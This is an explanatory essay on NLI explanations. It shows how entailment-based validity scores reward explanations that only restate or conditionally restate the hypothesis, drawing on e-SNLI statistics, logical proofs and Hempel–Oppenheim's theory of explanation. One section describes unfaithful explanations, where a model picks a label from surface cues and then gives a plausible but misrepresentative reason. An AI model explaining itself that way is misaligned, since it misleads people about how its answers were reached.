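# Explanations that only restate the hypothesis, and why entailment-based scores reward them

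## Explanations, entailment and what counts as restating a hypothesis

Language models often explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Grading these explanations by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic tests. A common one checks whether the answer follows logically from the explanation, but an explanation can pass it by just rewording the answer. Much of the research on this problem uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a person or a model reads two short texts, a premise (P) and a hypothesis (h), and chooses one of three labels for how the second relates to the first. *Entailment* means that h is true if P is, *contradiction* means that h is false if P is, and *neutral* means that P does not settle whether h is true.

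*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 labelled sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as a definitely true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a definitely false one.

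The workers could use what they knew about the world, so entailment in SNLI is looser than in logic and concerns what an ordinary reader would infer. Readers mostly agree about this. When four more workers labelled each of about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels matched for 98% of those pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

In this literature, an explanation (E) is any free text offered as the reason for a label or an answer. Several papers call it a "rationale". SNLI labels its sentence pairs but gives no reasons for the labels. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write explanations for these pairs, and filtered out some that followed obvious templates. They asked the workers to focus on what was not obvious and to skip the parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats unchanged.

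### One pair, three explanations

Take a pair from e-SNLI. The premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the label is entailment. Consider three explanations of that label:

- "A violin is an instrument."
- "A woman is playing an instrument."
- "Playing the violin implies playing an instrument."

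Only the first comes from the dataset. An ordinary reader can infer the hypothesis from the premise alone, since everyone knows what a violin is, but a formal proof needs another statement because no rule of logic connects "violin" with "instrument". "A violin is an instrument" supplies that connection. It is also a general fact, so it would work equally well in examples about a man selling a violin or a child dropping one.

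The second explanation is a *restatement*, which means it repeats the hypothesis, verbatim or in paraphrase, without giving a reason for it. Someone who doubted the hypothesis because they had never heard of violins would learn nothing from this explanation.

The third is a *conditional restatement*, which has the form "P implies h" and asserts that the hypothesis follows without saying why. The same doubter might work out from it that a violin must be some sort of instrument, but she would be supplying the reason herself. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *REV*: "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach". They call a sentence like this, which only joins the input and the label, a vacuous rationale.

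In practice, explanations that restate the hypothesis rarely copy it word for word. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, give an example from e-SNLI in which the hypothesis is "People are bandaging an injured head" and the explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound", where the added word barely changes the meaning.

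It is harder to decide which conditional explanations are empty. Camburu and colleagues count "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" among their uninformative templates, yet one of their own sample explanations is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", for the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck. This fits the template except that it omits the orange vest the man wears in the premise. It may still be close to the best explanation anyone can give. A simpler fact about violins explains the violin conditional, but no simpler fact obviously explains why leaning over a truck implies touching it. One could try "a person who leans over a truck rests on it", but many readers would find that no more enlightening. Whether a conditional counts as empty therefore depends partly on whether there was something more basic to say.

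### Restatement under the other two labels

An explanation of a contradiction restates the hypothesis when it only denies it, and an explanation of a neutral pair does so when it only says the hypothesis is uncertain. The table pairs the same violin premise with two invented hypotheses. Its fourth column gives a template for each label, taken from the list that Camburu and colleagues compiled.

| Label | Hypothesis | Restatement | Template that joins P and h | Informative explanation |
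|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A woman is playing an instrument. | A woman is playing an instrument. | "[P] implies [h]" | A violin is an instrument. |
| Contradiction | The woman is asleep. | The woman is not asleep. | "It can either be [P] or [h]" | People cannot play the violin in their sleep. |
| Neutral | The woman is a professional musician. | She may or may not be a professional. | "Just because [P] doesn't mean [h]" | Many amateurs play the violin. |

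For a neutral pair, Camburu and colleagues preferred the explanation "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". They said an explanation should make sense to someone who has not read the pair. The preferred sentence also contains a reason, while the other only states the label.

Language models produce the same forms. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of whether models explain themselves faithfully, quotes one explanation: "A man is present and eating, which matches the hypothesis". In another case, the text describes two laughing children in hooded tops, and the hypothesis is that they have Cockney accents. The model wrote that this "cannot be confirmed or denied" from the text. That is correct, and a neutral pair may not allow much more, since the label is used when information is missing. But an explanation can at least identify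 what is missing, for instance by pointing out that neither laughter nor clothing reveals an accent.

### False explanations and unfaithful ones

Suppose someone explains the violin pair with "A violin is a brass instrument". This is false, but it offers a reason from which the hypothesis follows, and a reader can check it against a dictionary and reject it. The explanation "A woman is playing an instrument" only restates the hypothesis. It is true whenever the premise is, but checking it doesn't help a reader understand why the hypothesis is true.

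An *unfaithful* explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Models can easily produce such explanations on SNLI because the wording of the hypotheses gives clues to the labels. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network given only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67% of test pairs. Words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are typical of entailed hypotheses, and "sleeping" is typical of contradicted ones. If a model picks "entailment" because of such a cue and then outputs "A violin is an instrument", the explanation is unfaithful even though it is true and informative.

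A bare restatement makes no claim about how anyone arrived at the label, so it can hardly misreport their reasoning. It may be true, and the person who wrote it may be sincere, but it doesn't explain the label. *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations* (Valentino and Freitas, 2024) lists faithfulness, logical validity and plausibility as separate properties for evaluators to measure, and none of these is the same as giving the reader a reason.

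### The entailment score and its three forms

Logical validity is the property that an *entailment score* measures. The term covers any score that rises when the explanation, alone or together with the premise, entails the hypothesis. For the version that includes the premise, the condition is

$$P \cup E \models h,$$

which means that h must be true in every situation where the premise and all the sentences of the explanation are true.

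Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, trace their version of this idea to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation should make the thing it explains highly likely. This is reasonable as a necessary condition, because if the hypothesis does not follow from an explanation, the explanation is incomplete or contains a mistake.

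The score comes in three forms, which differ in who or what decides that the entailment holds.

Valentino and colleagues had researchers in language processing and semantics examine explanations from three datasets. For an e-SNLI pair, the premise and the explanation serve as the premises of an argument, and the hypothesis serves as its conclusion. The annotators translate the sentences into logical formulas, decide whether the conclusion follows, and assign the explanation to one of five classes. Two classes are for valid arguments, with and without redundant premises. The other three are for arguments that lack a plausible premise, arguments that contain an identifiable logical error, and explanations that yield no discernible argument. The paper's example of an explanation that gives a valid argument with no redundant premises is "A violin is an instrument".

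A trained classifier can estimate the probability that one text entails another. If an evaluator leaves out the premise, the score estimates whether the explanation alone entails the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists answer entailment among its metrics for auditing explanations of answers to questions about images, along with fluency, readability and lexical diversity.

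Chan and colleagues include the premise, and replace the classifier with a large language model that chooses among three labels using plain definitions. Their prompt defines entailment as the hypothesis being "most likely true given the premise", which is again the ordinary reader's standard. Unusually, their pairs start out as contradictions, and the explanation has to reconcile them. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are consistent if she buys it for her colleagues. The prompt for writing explanations forbids trivial repetition of the premise or the hypothesis. A second check, that the explanation must not contradict the premise, would normally catch a copied hypothesis as well. It would not catch one in pairs that start out as entailments, because there the hypothesis already agrees with the premise.

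**A theorem prover's verdict.** Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, call an explanation logically valid if and only if the premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis, and they leave the decision to Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model first translates the sentences into logic, a step known as autoformalisation. The violin pair is one of their worked examples. The explanation becomes an axiom:

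$$\forall x\,(\text{Violin}(x) \rightarrow \text{Instrument}(x))$$

The premise becomes an assumption. Without the smile and the turquoise background, it reads

$$\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Violin}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y),$$

where e is an event of playing, x is the one who plays and y is the thing played. The goal is to show that some woman, some instrument and some event of playing stand in the same relation. The proof takes the violin y from the assumption, applies the axiom to conclude that y is an instrument, and has everything it needs. Without the axiom it stops, because the predicate "Instrument" occurs nowhere in the assumption.

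Each explanation gets a yes or no verdict, and the score for a dataset is the percentage of explanations for which the prover finds a proof. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improves the translation and the search for proofs but keeps the same definition of validity.

All these forms suit the entailment label best, and Valentino and colleagues restricted their e-SNLI sample to pairs with that label. For a contradiction, an evaluator can replace h with its negation. For a neutral pair, there is nothing to prove, because the premise and explanation together should entail neither h nor its negation.

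### Two scores that are easy to mistake for it

Some metrics measure how well an explanation helps someone predict a label. Chen and colleagues describe two of them, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) and rationale quality (RQ). Both compare a model that sees the input and the explanation with a model that sees only the input:

$$\mathbb{1}[y \mid x, r] - \mathbb{1}[y \mid x]$$

Here x is the input, r is the explanation, and each term is 1 if the model predicts the label y and 0 otherwise. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one and 0 if it changes nothing. For RQ, y is the correct label. For LAS, y is the label that the explained model chose, and the average corrects for label leakage, which is wording in the explanation that gives the label away.

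Recent work uses the same idea in other settings. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), a language model labels NLI pairs from a prompt that contains a generated explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people guess how a model will answer a follow-up question, first from its earlier answer alone and then with its explanation as well. None of these procedures tests whether h follows from E. An explanation could raise a model's accuracy because it contains a phrase that hints at the label, even if it doesn't entail h.

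Other metrics do use entailment, but between a generated text and a reference text. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, introduce a benchmark named OrderProbe, in which models unscramble four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and explain what each one means. Its score for "logical validity" is

$$S_{\text{Logic}} = \max_{r}\,\max\{P(e \Rightarrow r),\; P(r \Rightarrow e)\},$$

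where e is the model's explanation, r runs over the accepted meanings of the expression, and P is an NLI classifier's probability of entailment. Entailment in either direction is enough. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) applies a similar comparison to question answering, with the probability of entailment between a candidate answer and a reference answer as the score. In both cases the task is to match the reference, so a paraphrase of it deserves full marks.

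The two uses of entailment give different results for the violin pair. If the reference is "A violin is an instrument", the restatement "A woman is playing an instrument" should score badly, because neither sentence entails the other. But this depends on having a good reference. In the bandaged head example, the human explanation in e-SNLI itself restates the hypothesis, so a model that repeated the hypothesis would match it almost perfectly.

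## How often human-written explanations restate the hypothesis

The sentence about the bandaged head wound is in e-SNLI despite several rules that should have kept it out. Camburu and colleagues collected the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the label from SNLI, and had to justify a label that someone else had chosen. They wrote one explanation for every training pair and three for every pair in the validation and test sets.

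In the published version of their paper, Camburu and colleagues report that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403. (Another version gives the average as 860, which would mean more than five million explanations.) The spread is so wide that a fairly small group of people probably wrote much of the dataset, and their habits would show throughout it.

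### The rules for writing an explanation

For entailment pairs, the instructions required workers to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise, but one reason was enough for contradiction or neutral pairs.

Workers first highlighted the words they thought essential to the label. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment pair, and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis. The explanation then had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words, with the same spelling, and include other words too, since a correct explanation should state a link between the keywords. A check in the browser rejected explanations shorter than three tokens (roughly, words) and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

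The collected explanations then went through a filter for templates. In the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu reasons that a sentence like "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" is uninformative because a program could produce it automatically. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, counts 56 templates on the list. They include the bare hypothesis, "There is [hypothesis]" and "[hypothesis] in both sentences". The filter caught an explanation if fewer than 10 characters had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into a filled-in template (an edit distance below 10).

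The filter flagged 11% of all explanations as nearly identical to an empty template, even though workers were instructed to focus on what was not obvious and the browser had already blocked exact copies. Camburu and colleagues collected new explanations to replace them.

### Restatements that pass the rules

A paraphrase of the hypothesis is enough to pass the checks. For the violin pair, a worker could highlight "playing" in the premise and write "The lady is playing a musical instrument". This is long enough, uses the highlighted word along with others, and copies neither sentence. The template filter would also keep it, because it is at least twelve character edits away from the hypothesis.

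Conditional restatements pass if the worker shortens the premise. The sentence about the man and the pickup truck passes because leaving out "in an orange vest" is enough to exceed the ten-character threshold.

Neutral pairs have the same problem. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) includes an e-SNLI example in which a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane, and the hypothesis is that the person is training the horse for a competition. The worker's explanation, "the person is not necessarily training his horse", only restates the label. The researchers' version adds that the person might be riding for pleasure.

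It is more puzzling that the filter missed the bandaged-head sentence. The sentence adds only one word (six characters) to its hypothesis, and the bare hypothesis is on the list of templates. Perhaps it was written as a replacement in the second round, and nobody ran the filter again.

Later users of the dataset have applied stricter rules. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) dropped every training example whose explanation contains the full text of the premise or the hypothesis, ignoring capitalization, which left about 532,000 examples. This rule would remove the bandaged-head sentence if it also ignores the full stop at the end of the hypothesis. It would still keep the sentence about the lady with the musical instrument.

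Filtering out more templates would not obviously help, because some formulaic explanations are good. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that e-SNLI explanations largely follow 28 label-specific templates even after the filtering, and they ask how these differ from the 56 that Camburu and colleagues removed. One remaining template is "X is another form of Y", where X and Y can be single words, such as "violin" and "instrument", so the explanation can supply a missing fact. The removed templates have slots for whole sentences, and relating the entire premise to the entire hypothesis usually just asserts the label.

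Camburu and colleagues also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand. They gave partial credit when a worker mentioned only some of the required reasons, and none for uninformative templates. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. They report a total of 9.62%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because SNLI has about equal numbers of each label and the plain average is about 12%. The error rates don't show how many explanations were restatements, because they also count incomplete and false explanations. But entailment pairs, where restating the hypothesis produces a true sentence, were the hardest to explain.

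### Explanations written without the premise

Camburu and colleagues used the same grading standard in a later experiment, which tested whether a model could write correct explanations by exploiting the cues in SNLI's hypotheses. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence word by word, to generate an explanation from the hypothesis alone. Its explanations for the first 100 test pairs earned 6.83 points out of 100, including partial credit. A classifier with the same kind of encoder, also limited to the hypothesis, labeled 66 of the same 100 pairs correctly. The researchers concluded that, for this architecture, correct explanations are about ten times harder to get from spurious cues than correct labels are.

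Some of that gap arises only because these early networks generated poor explanations. A similar network that received both sentences scored just 49.8. Still, removing the premise lowered explanation scores far more than label accuracy, which was about 84% on the full test set for a classifier given both sentences.

The result depends on human graders who want a reason, and who would have given a zero to any explanation that only copied the hypothesis. An entailment score would have passed such a copy on every entailment pair. The network could have produced these copies without any information about the premise, because it received the whole hypothesis as input.

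### Explanation Entailment Verification

The best evidence on how often human explanations restate the hypothesis comes from Valentino and colleagues. They applied their procedure, Explanation Entailment Verification, to e-SNLI and to two datasets of multiple-choice science questions, WorldTree and QASC. Researchers wrote or assembled the WorldTree explanations, which average six sentences. Crowd workers built each QASC explanation from two facts in an existing collection.

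For the science questions, the annotators first insert the correct answer into the question to make a statement, which becomes the conclusion. They then translate and check the argument as they do for the e-SNLI pairs.

Their worked example from WorldTree shows how much this can reveal. The question asks which trait of bean plants is unaffected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Most readers would accept this. But in simplified form, the last fact about a characteristic w is

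$$\text{Acquired}(w) \rightarrow \text{Affected}(w),$$

and nothing follows from it about characteristics that are not acquired. The argument needs the reverse:

$$\text{Affected}(w) \rightarrow \text{Acquired}(w).$$

Since seed type is not acquired, the environment would then not affect it. The researchers chose this charitable reading because everyday English is vague about the direction of such generalisations. Even so, the proof fails, because the question is about *changes* in the environment and the explanation never connects these with the environment itself. They therefore classified the explanation as "missing plausible premise". A less charitable annotator could have called the reversed implication a logical error.

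The results depend on how the five classes are defined. A valid argument counts as redundant if at least one premise is not needed to derive the conclusion, which includes arguments with several premises where the conclusion just repeats one of them. A logical error means the writer apparently confused "and" with "or" or "some" with "all", or reversed an implication. If neither such an error nor an obvious missing premise accounts for why the conclusion does not follow, the explanation is classed as having no discernible argument.

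Two annotators divided the work, with 20 items in common to measure agreement. They chose the same class for 75% of the shared e-SNLI items and 70% of those in each of the other datasets. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

The results are below. The numbers in brackets are the counts that the percentages imply.

| Class | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 31.37% (16) | 17.65% (9) | 12.24% (6) |
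| Valid, but redundant premises | 31.37% (16) | 7.84% (4) | 26.53% (13) |
| Missing plausible premise | 17.65% (9) | 21.57% (11) | 38.78% (19) |
| Logical error | 9.80% (5) | 17.65% (9) | 6.12% (3) |
| No discernible argument | 9.80% (5) | 35.29% (18) | 16.33% (8) |
| **All valid** | 62.74% (32) | 25.49% (13) | 38.77% (19) |

Valentino and colleagues conclude that most human explanations are invalid arguments, which is true on average across the three datasets. (Their text gives QASC's invalid share as 62.74%, but its three invalid classes add up to 74.51%.) In e-SNLI, however, 62.74% of explanations are valid. Half of these are in the redundant class, which the researchers describe, in discussing e-SNLI, as cases where the explanation "simply repeats the content of the conclusion". Without that class, the valid share falls to 31.37%.

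### How far to trust the 31%

Valentino and colleagues say they drew 100 items from each dataset, but the e-SNLI figure of 31.37% can't come from a sample of 100. The only sample size up to 100 that gives this figure is 51, and the other e-SNLI percentages also correspond to whole numbers of items out of 51. The QASC percentages fit a sample of 51 too, and the WorldTree percentages fit 49 or 98.

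On that basis, 16 of the 51 sampled e-SNLI explanations are redundant, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 20% to 45%. With 100 items, it would have been about 23% to 41%. Of the 32 valid explanations, 16 are redundant, so the true share among valid explanations could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. These intervals assume a simple random sample, but the researchers drew several samples and kept the one whose verbs best matched the whole dataset, which should make it more typical, if anything. The intervals also don't account for disagreements between annotators, which could easily move a few items from one class to another.

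The redundant class also includes explanations that repeat nothing but contain an unnecessary fact. If someone explained the violin pair with "A violin is an instrument, and it has four strings", the detail about strings would make the explanation redundant, so it would be in the same class as a copied hypothesis. WorldTree explanations have about six sentences, and surplus facts probably make them redundant more often than repetition does. Most e-SNLI explanations are a single sentence and have less room for surplus facts, so the researchers' description is plausible there, but they don't report a separate count of repetitions.

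The 31.37% figure may also understate the share of e-SNLI explanations that give no reason, because it estimates only how often they repeat the hypothesis outright. A conditional restatement such as "Playing the violin implies playing an instrument" makes the argument valid, and the derivation needs it, so it belongs in the best class, "valid and non-redundant", along with "A violin is an instrument". Some of the 16 explanations in that class may be conditional restatements.

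### Pairs that leave nothing to explain

Valentino and colleagues attribute these restatements more to the entailment pairs than to the workers who wrote the explanations. In many pairs, the words of the hypothesis are a subset of the words of the premise. For example, someone who reads "Two children wearing hooded tops laughing with each other" needs no knowledge of the world to accept that children are laughing, because the hypothesis only drops some detail. In their view, any explanation of such a pair will be redundant.

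Camburu and colleagues had noticed the same thing while grading. They write that a hypothesis which is almost a subset of the premise prompted workers to repeat it as a statement, and that workers had an incentive to keep their answers short. The instruction to skip whatever the hypothesis repeats from the premise probably made this worse. When the premise contained everything in the hypothesis, workers had nothing left to write about, but the form still required an explanation.

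A worker could still explain that the hypothesis only leaves out details, and that leaving out details usually keeps a sentence true. That explanation is correct and gives the real reason for the label, but it would be the same for thousands of pairs. The filter's list of templates also includes a version of it, "[hypothesis] is a less specific rephrasing of [premise]".

Careful writers also struggle with these pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote their own explanations for a set of training examples to improve on the crowd workers' explanations. For the premise "Children smiling and waving at camera" and the hypothesis "There are children present", the crowd worker had written that the children must be present for anyone to see them smiling and waving. The researchers wrote that the children are part of the event of smiling at the camera and are therefore present at it. Their version is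 longer, but it probably wouldn't convince a reader who doubted the hypothesis.

If this account is right, the rate of restatement depends heavily on which pairs a dataset contains. The e-SNLI figure comes from short photo captions, where dropping a few words is an easy way to write a definitely true statement. The figure may not hold for longer or more technical texts.

### Restatement in explanations written by models

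Wiegreffe and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each explanation for 250 SNLI test pairs, both the human-written ones from e-SNLI and those by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One yes-or-no question was whether the explanation gave new facts, information or reasoning that the pair and its label did not already state. The mean rating was 0.2 for the human explanations and 0.1 for GPT-3's. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, as negative means elsewhere in the results suggest, workers answered yes about 60% of the time for the human explanations and 55% for GPT-3's.

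Those percentages are unreliable as rates of restatement, because the raters did not agree on which explanations were empty. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.14 for the e-SNLI explanations and −0.01 for GPT-3's. The study is more informative about which explanations people accept. Across SNLI and a second task, the correlation between an explanation's giving new information and its overall acceptability was only 0.05, the lowest of the six attributes tested. The correlation for grammar was 0.31.

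*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) gives a more direct figure. The researchers had text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, predict which labels people might give a pair of sentences and explain each label. One researcher then judged the explanations for 35 randomly chosen pairs without knowing which of two prompts had produced them. An explanation counted as "specific" if it went beyond describing what the two sentences do or do not state.

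Of the 68 explanations that the model wrote before choosing a label, 38.2% were specific, as were 37.1% of the 70 that it wrote afterwards. The other 62% or so only restated the pair of sentences. Among explanations for the entailment label, 23 of 33 did this. New information appeared in 10.3% of the explanations written before the label and 5.7% of those written after it. The judge found that about 81% of the explanations supported their labels, so many supported the label without adding anything to the two sentences.

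The sample was small and had a single judge. Restating the premise counted as well as restating the hypothesis, and people disagree about the label for most of the pairs. Jiang and colleagues also asked people to explain labels they had chosen themselves. The instructions prohibited simply repeating the sentences and advised against "Just because X doesn't mean Y". The researchers did not grade these explanations for specificity, so there is no human rate to compare with the model's 62%. That figure is also for a model from 2022 and can't be assumed to apply to the models of 2026.

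Three studies from 2025 use newer models, but none reports how often explanations restate the hypothesis. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts 3,108 e-SNLI explanations into eight kinds of reasoning but has no category for explanations that contain no reasoning. In one pair, the premise describes a person "with a pile of coconuts on the ground", and the hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts. A worker's explanation was "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts". The annotator classed this as semantic reasoning, though it comes close to a conditional restatement. The study also compares explanations from three language models with human ones in wording and meaning. A model can do well on this comparison by imitating the workers' restatements.

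In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four models write explanations for 500 pairs. Their prompt told the models not to repeat an idea across explanations, but a single explanation could still restate the hypothesis. The researchers removed 60 outputs by hand, all because they were incomplete, partly in Chinese, or said that no explanation was possible. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* covers 840 e-SNLI pairs and four models. Its quality scores measure clarity, coherence, structure and overlap with the human explanations.

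A rate of restatement would be hard to interpret without knowing the pairs. For the laughing children, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* quotes a model's explanation, which describes the hypothesis as "a simplified version of the information provided in the text" and lists the details the hypothesis omits. This is close to one of the templates that Camburu and colleagues filtered out as uninformative, but it is the correct explanation for that pair.

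## Why a restatement passes a test of logical entailment

Valentino and colleagues correctly applied the usual criterion, that P and E together entail h, when they counted the sentence about the bandaged head wound as a valid argument. Good explanations meet this criterion, but so do several kinds of text that explain nothing.

### Four ways to pass without explaining

1. E contains h. Every statement entails itself (reflexivity), and extra premises never undo an entailment (monotonicity), so h follows from P and h together. "A woman is playing an instrument" therefore passes for the violin pair, as does any longer text that includes it.
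2. P already entails h. By monotonicity, any E at all then passes. If two children in hooded tops are laughing, then children are laughing, and "Grass is green" is as valid an explanation of this as a careful one.
3. E is the conditional "if P then h". Together with P, it yields h by modus ponens, the rule for inferring the second half of a conditional from the conditional and its first half.
4. E contradicts itself or P. An entailment fails only if some situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes contradictory statements all true, so they entail everything. "No woman is playing the violin" contradicts the violin premise and so passes, though researchers who use theorem provers can run a separate test for contradictions.

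An explanation that copies the hypothesis passes the test even when the premise does not support that hypothesis. The violin premise does not establish whether the woman is a professional musician, but the explanation "The woman is a professional musician" still entails the hypothesis that she is one. A pass is therefore no evidence that the label is right unless someone also checks the explanation itself.

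### The weakest explanation that passes

All four cases have something in common. Treat the premise as a single statement, and write P → h for the conditional that is false only when P is true and h is false. Then

$$P \cup E \models h \quad\text{if and only if}\quad E \models (P \rightarrow h).$$

To prove this from left to right, assume that P and E together entail h, and take any situation in which E is true. If P is false there, P → h is true, because it is false only when P is true and h is false. If P is true there, h is also true, because P and E together entail it, so P → h is true. Hence E entails P → h.

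For the right-to-left direction, suppose that E entails P → h. In any situation where P and E are both true, P → h is also true, and since P is true, h must be true. So P and E together entail h.

An explanation passes exactly when it entails the conditional restatement, "if P, then h". Every good explanation does, but so do the empty ones. A copy of h entails the conditional because a conditional with a true second half is true. A contradiction entails it because a contradiction entails everything. An explanation that contradicts P entails it by ruling out the only case in which the conditional could be false, where P is true and h is false. When P already entails h, the conditional is a truth of logic, so any explanation entails it.

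In the violin example, if every violin is an instrument, then a woman who is playing a violin is playing an instrument. "Every violin is an instrument" therefore entails "If a woman is playing the violin, a woman is playing an instrument". The conditional does not entail that every violin is an instrument. In a world where violins were only ornaments and nobody played them, the conditional would be true because its first half was false, but violins would not be instruments.

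Most readers take the English sentence "Playing the violin implies playing an instrument" to be about anyone who plays the violin. That makes it stronger than the conditional about one woman, but weaker than the fact about violins, which also covers violins that nobody is playing.

For a reader who accepts the premise P, the bare conditional P → h carries the same information as the hypothesis h, because whenever P is true, the conditional is true exactly when h is. A reader who accepts P but doubts h therefore has just as much reason to doubt the conditional.

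### Removing unnecessary premises

An evaluator might try to exclude empty explanations by requiring every sentence to be necessary, so that the argument fails if any one is dropped. This requirement catches padding, such as the detail that a violin has four strings, but an explanation that consists only of h still passes. If h is dropped, only the violin premise remains, and the hypothesis does not follow from it in formal logic.

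The rule works better if the premise must be necessary too. When the explanation is a copy of h, h follows without P, which is why the bandaged-head sentence went into the "redundant" class. The conditional restatement still passes, however, because h follows from neither P nor P → h alone. The absurd explanation "If a woman is smiling, a woman is playing an instrument" also passes, because it relies on the premise's mention that the woman is smiling.

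The stricter rule also rejects every explanation, even a correct one, of pairs like the laughing children, where the premise is sufficient by itself.

Preferring the explanation that assumes the least would make matters worse. By the proof above, the winner would always be the conditional restatement.

### Self-explanation in the philosophy of science

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone scored the output of language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern discussion began with the deductive-nomological model, which treats an explanation as a deduction from laws. Valentino and Freitas present this model, among others, to researchers on NLI explanations, and complain that work in the field still draws too little on such theories.

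In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim begin with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises because the glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury, and the mercury then expands more than the glass did. This explanation combines general laws about glass and mercury with facts about the particular thermometer, and together they entail that the mercury drops and then rises.

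Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The statement to be explained must follow logically from the explanation. The explanation must contain general laws that are required for the deduction, it must be testable by experiment or observation, and all of its sentences must be true. An entailment score measures only the first condition.

The violin pair fits their scheme if "All violins are instruments" is the law and the premise supplies the particular facts. Their formal definition of a law allows this because it includes generalisations that are true by the meaning of the words, such as "All fathers are male".

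Requiring an explanation to include a law does not by itself exclude restatements, because someone can add an irrelevant law. Hempel and Oppenheim observe that the law of gravitation and the fact "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" together entail that Mary is blonde but do not explain why she is. They therefore require that the statement being explained follow from the law and the particular facts together, but not from the facts alone. This rules out what they call complete self-explanation.

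They then showed that this was not enough. Let T be "All metals are good conductors of heat" and h be "Mt. Everest is snowcapped". The law entails a statement about one object, which can be called s: "If the Eiffel Tower is metal, it is a good conductor of heat." Now choose

$$C = (s \rightarrow h).$$

C, the conditional "if s, then h", is true because h is true: Everest does have snow on it. The law about metals, T, entails s, the statement about the Eiffel Tower, and s and C together entail h by modus ponens. C alone does not entail h. The law would thus explain the snow on Everest, and the same method would let any true law explain any particular fact. C is a conditional restatement, with s in place of the premise.

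Hempel and Oppenheim's diagnosis was that nobody who accepts T could establish C without first establishing h. Since T guarantees s, the only way to find out that "if s then h" is true is to find out that h is. Such an explanation could never have helped anyone predict the snow, and they held that a full explanation must be able to serve as a prediction. Their repair requires at least one possible set of simple observations that is compatible with T and entails C but not h. (A simple observation here means that a named thing has or lacks some property or relation.)

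This repair would be less decisive if applied to NLI, with the premise in the role of T. If a is the woman and b is the violin, someone could establish "If a is playing the violin b, then a is playing the instrument b" by examining b and finding that it is an instrument, without checking whether anyone is playing it. The conditional restatement would pass because its two halves overlap, whereas the Eiffel Tower has nothing to do with snow.

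### The triviality results and later repairs

Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved that the repaired definition was still far too loose. Roughly, they showed that it lets almost any theory count as explaining almost any statement of particular fact. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, works through a case in which the theory is "Everyone is imperfect" and the fact to be explained is that Hempel is male.

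The trick is to weaken the theory until it mentions the right predicates. If everyone is imperfect, then for any two people x and y the following is also true:

$$T' = \forall x\,\forall y\,[\text{Imperfect}(x) \lor (\text{Philosopher}(y) \rightarrow \text{Male}(y))]$$

The particular fact C can be "If Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male", which is true because Hempel was male. (W. V. Quine was another philosopher.)

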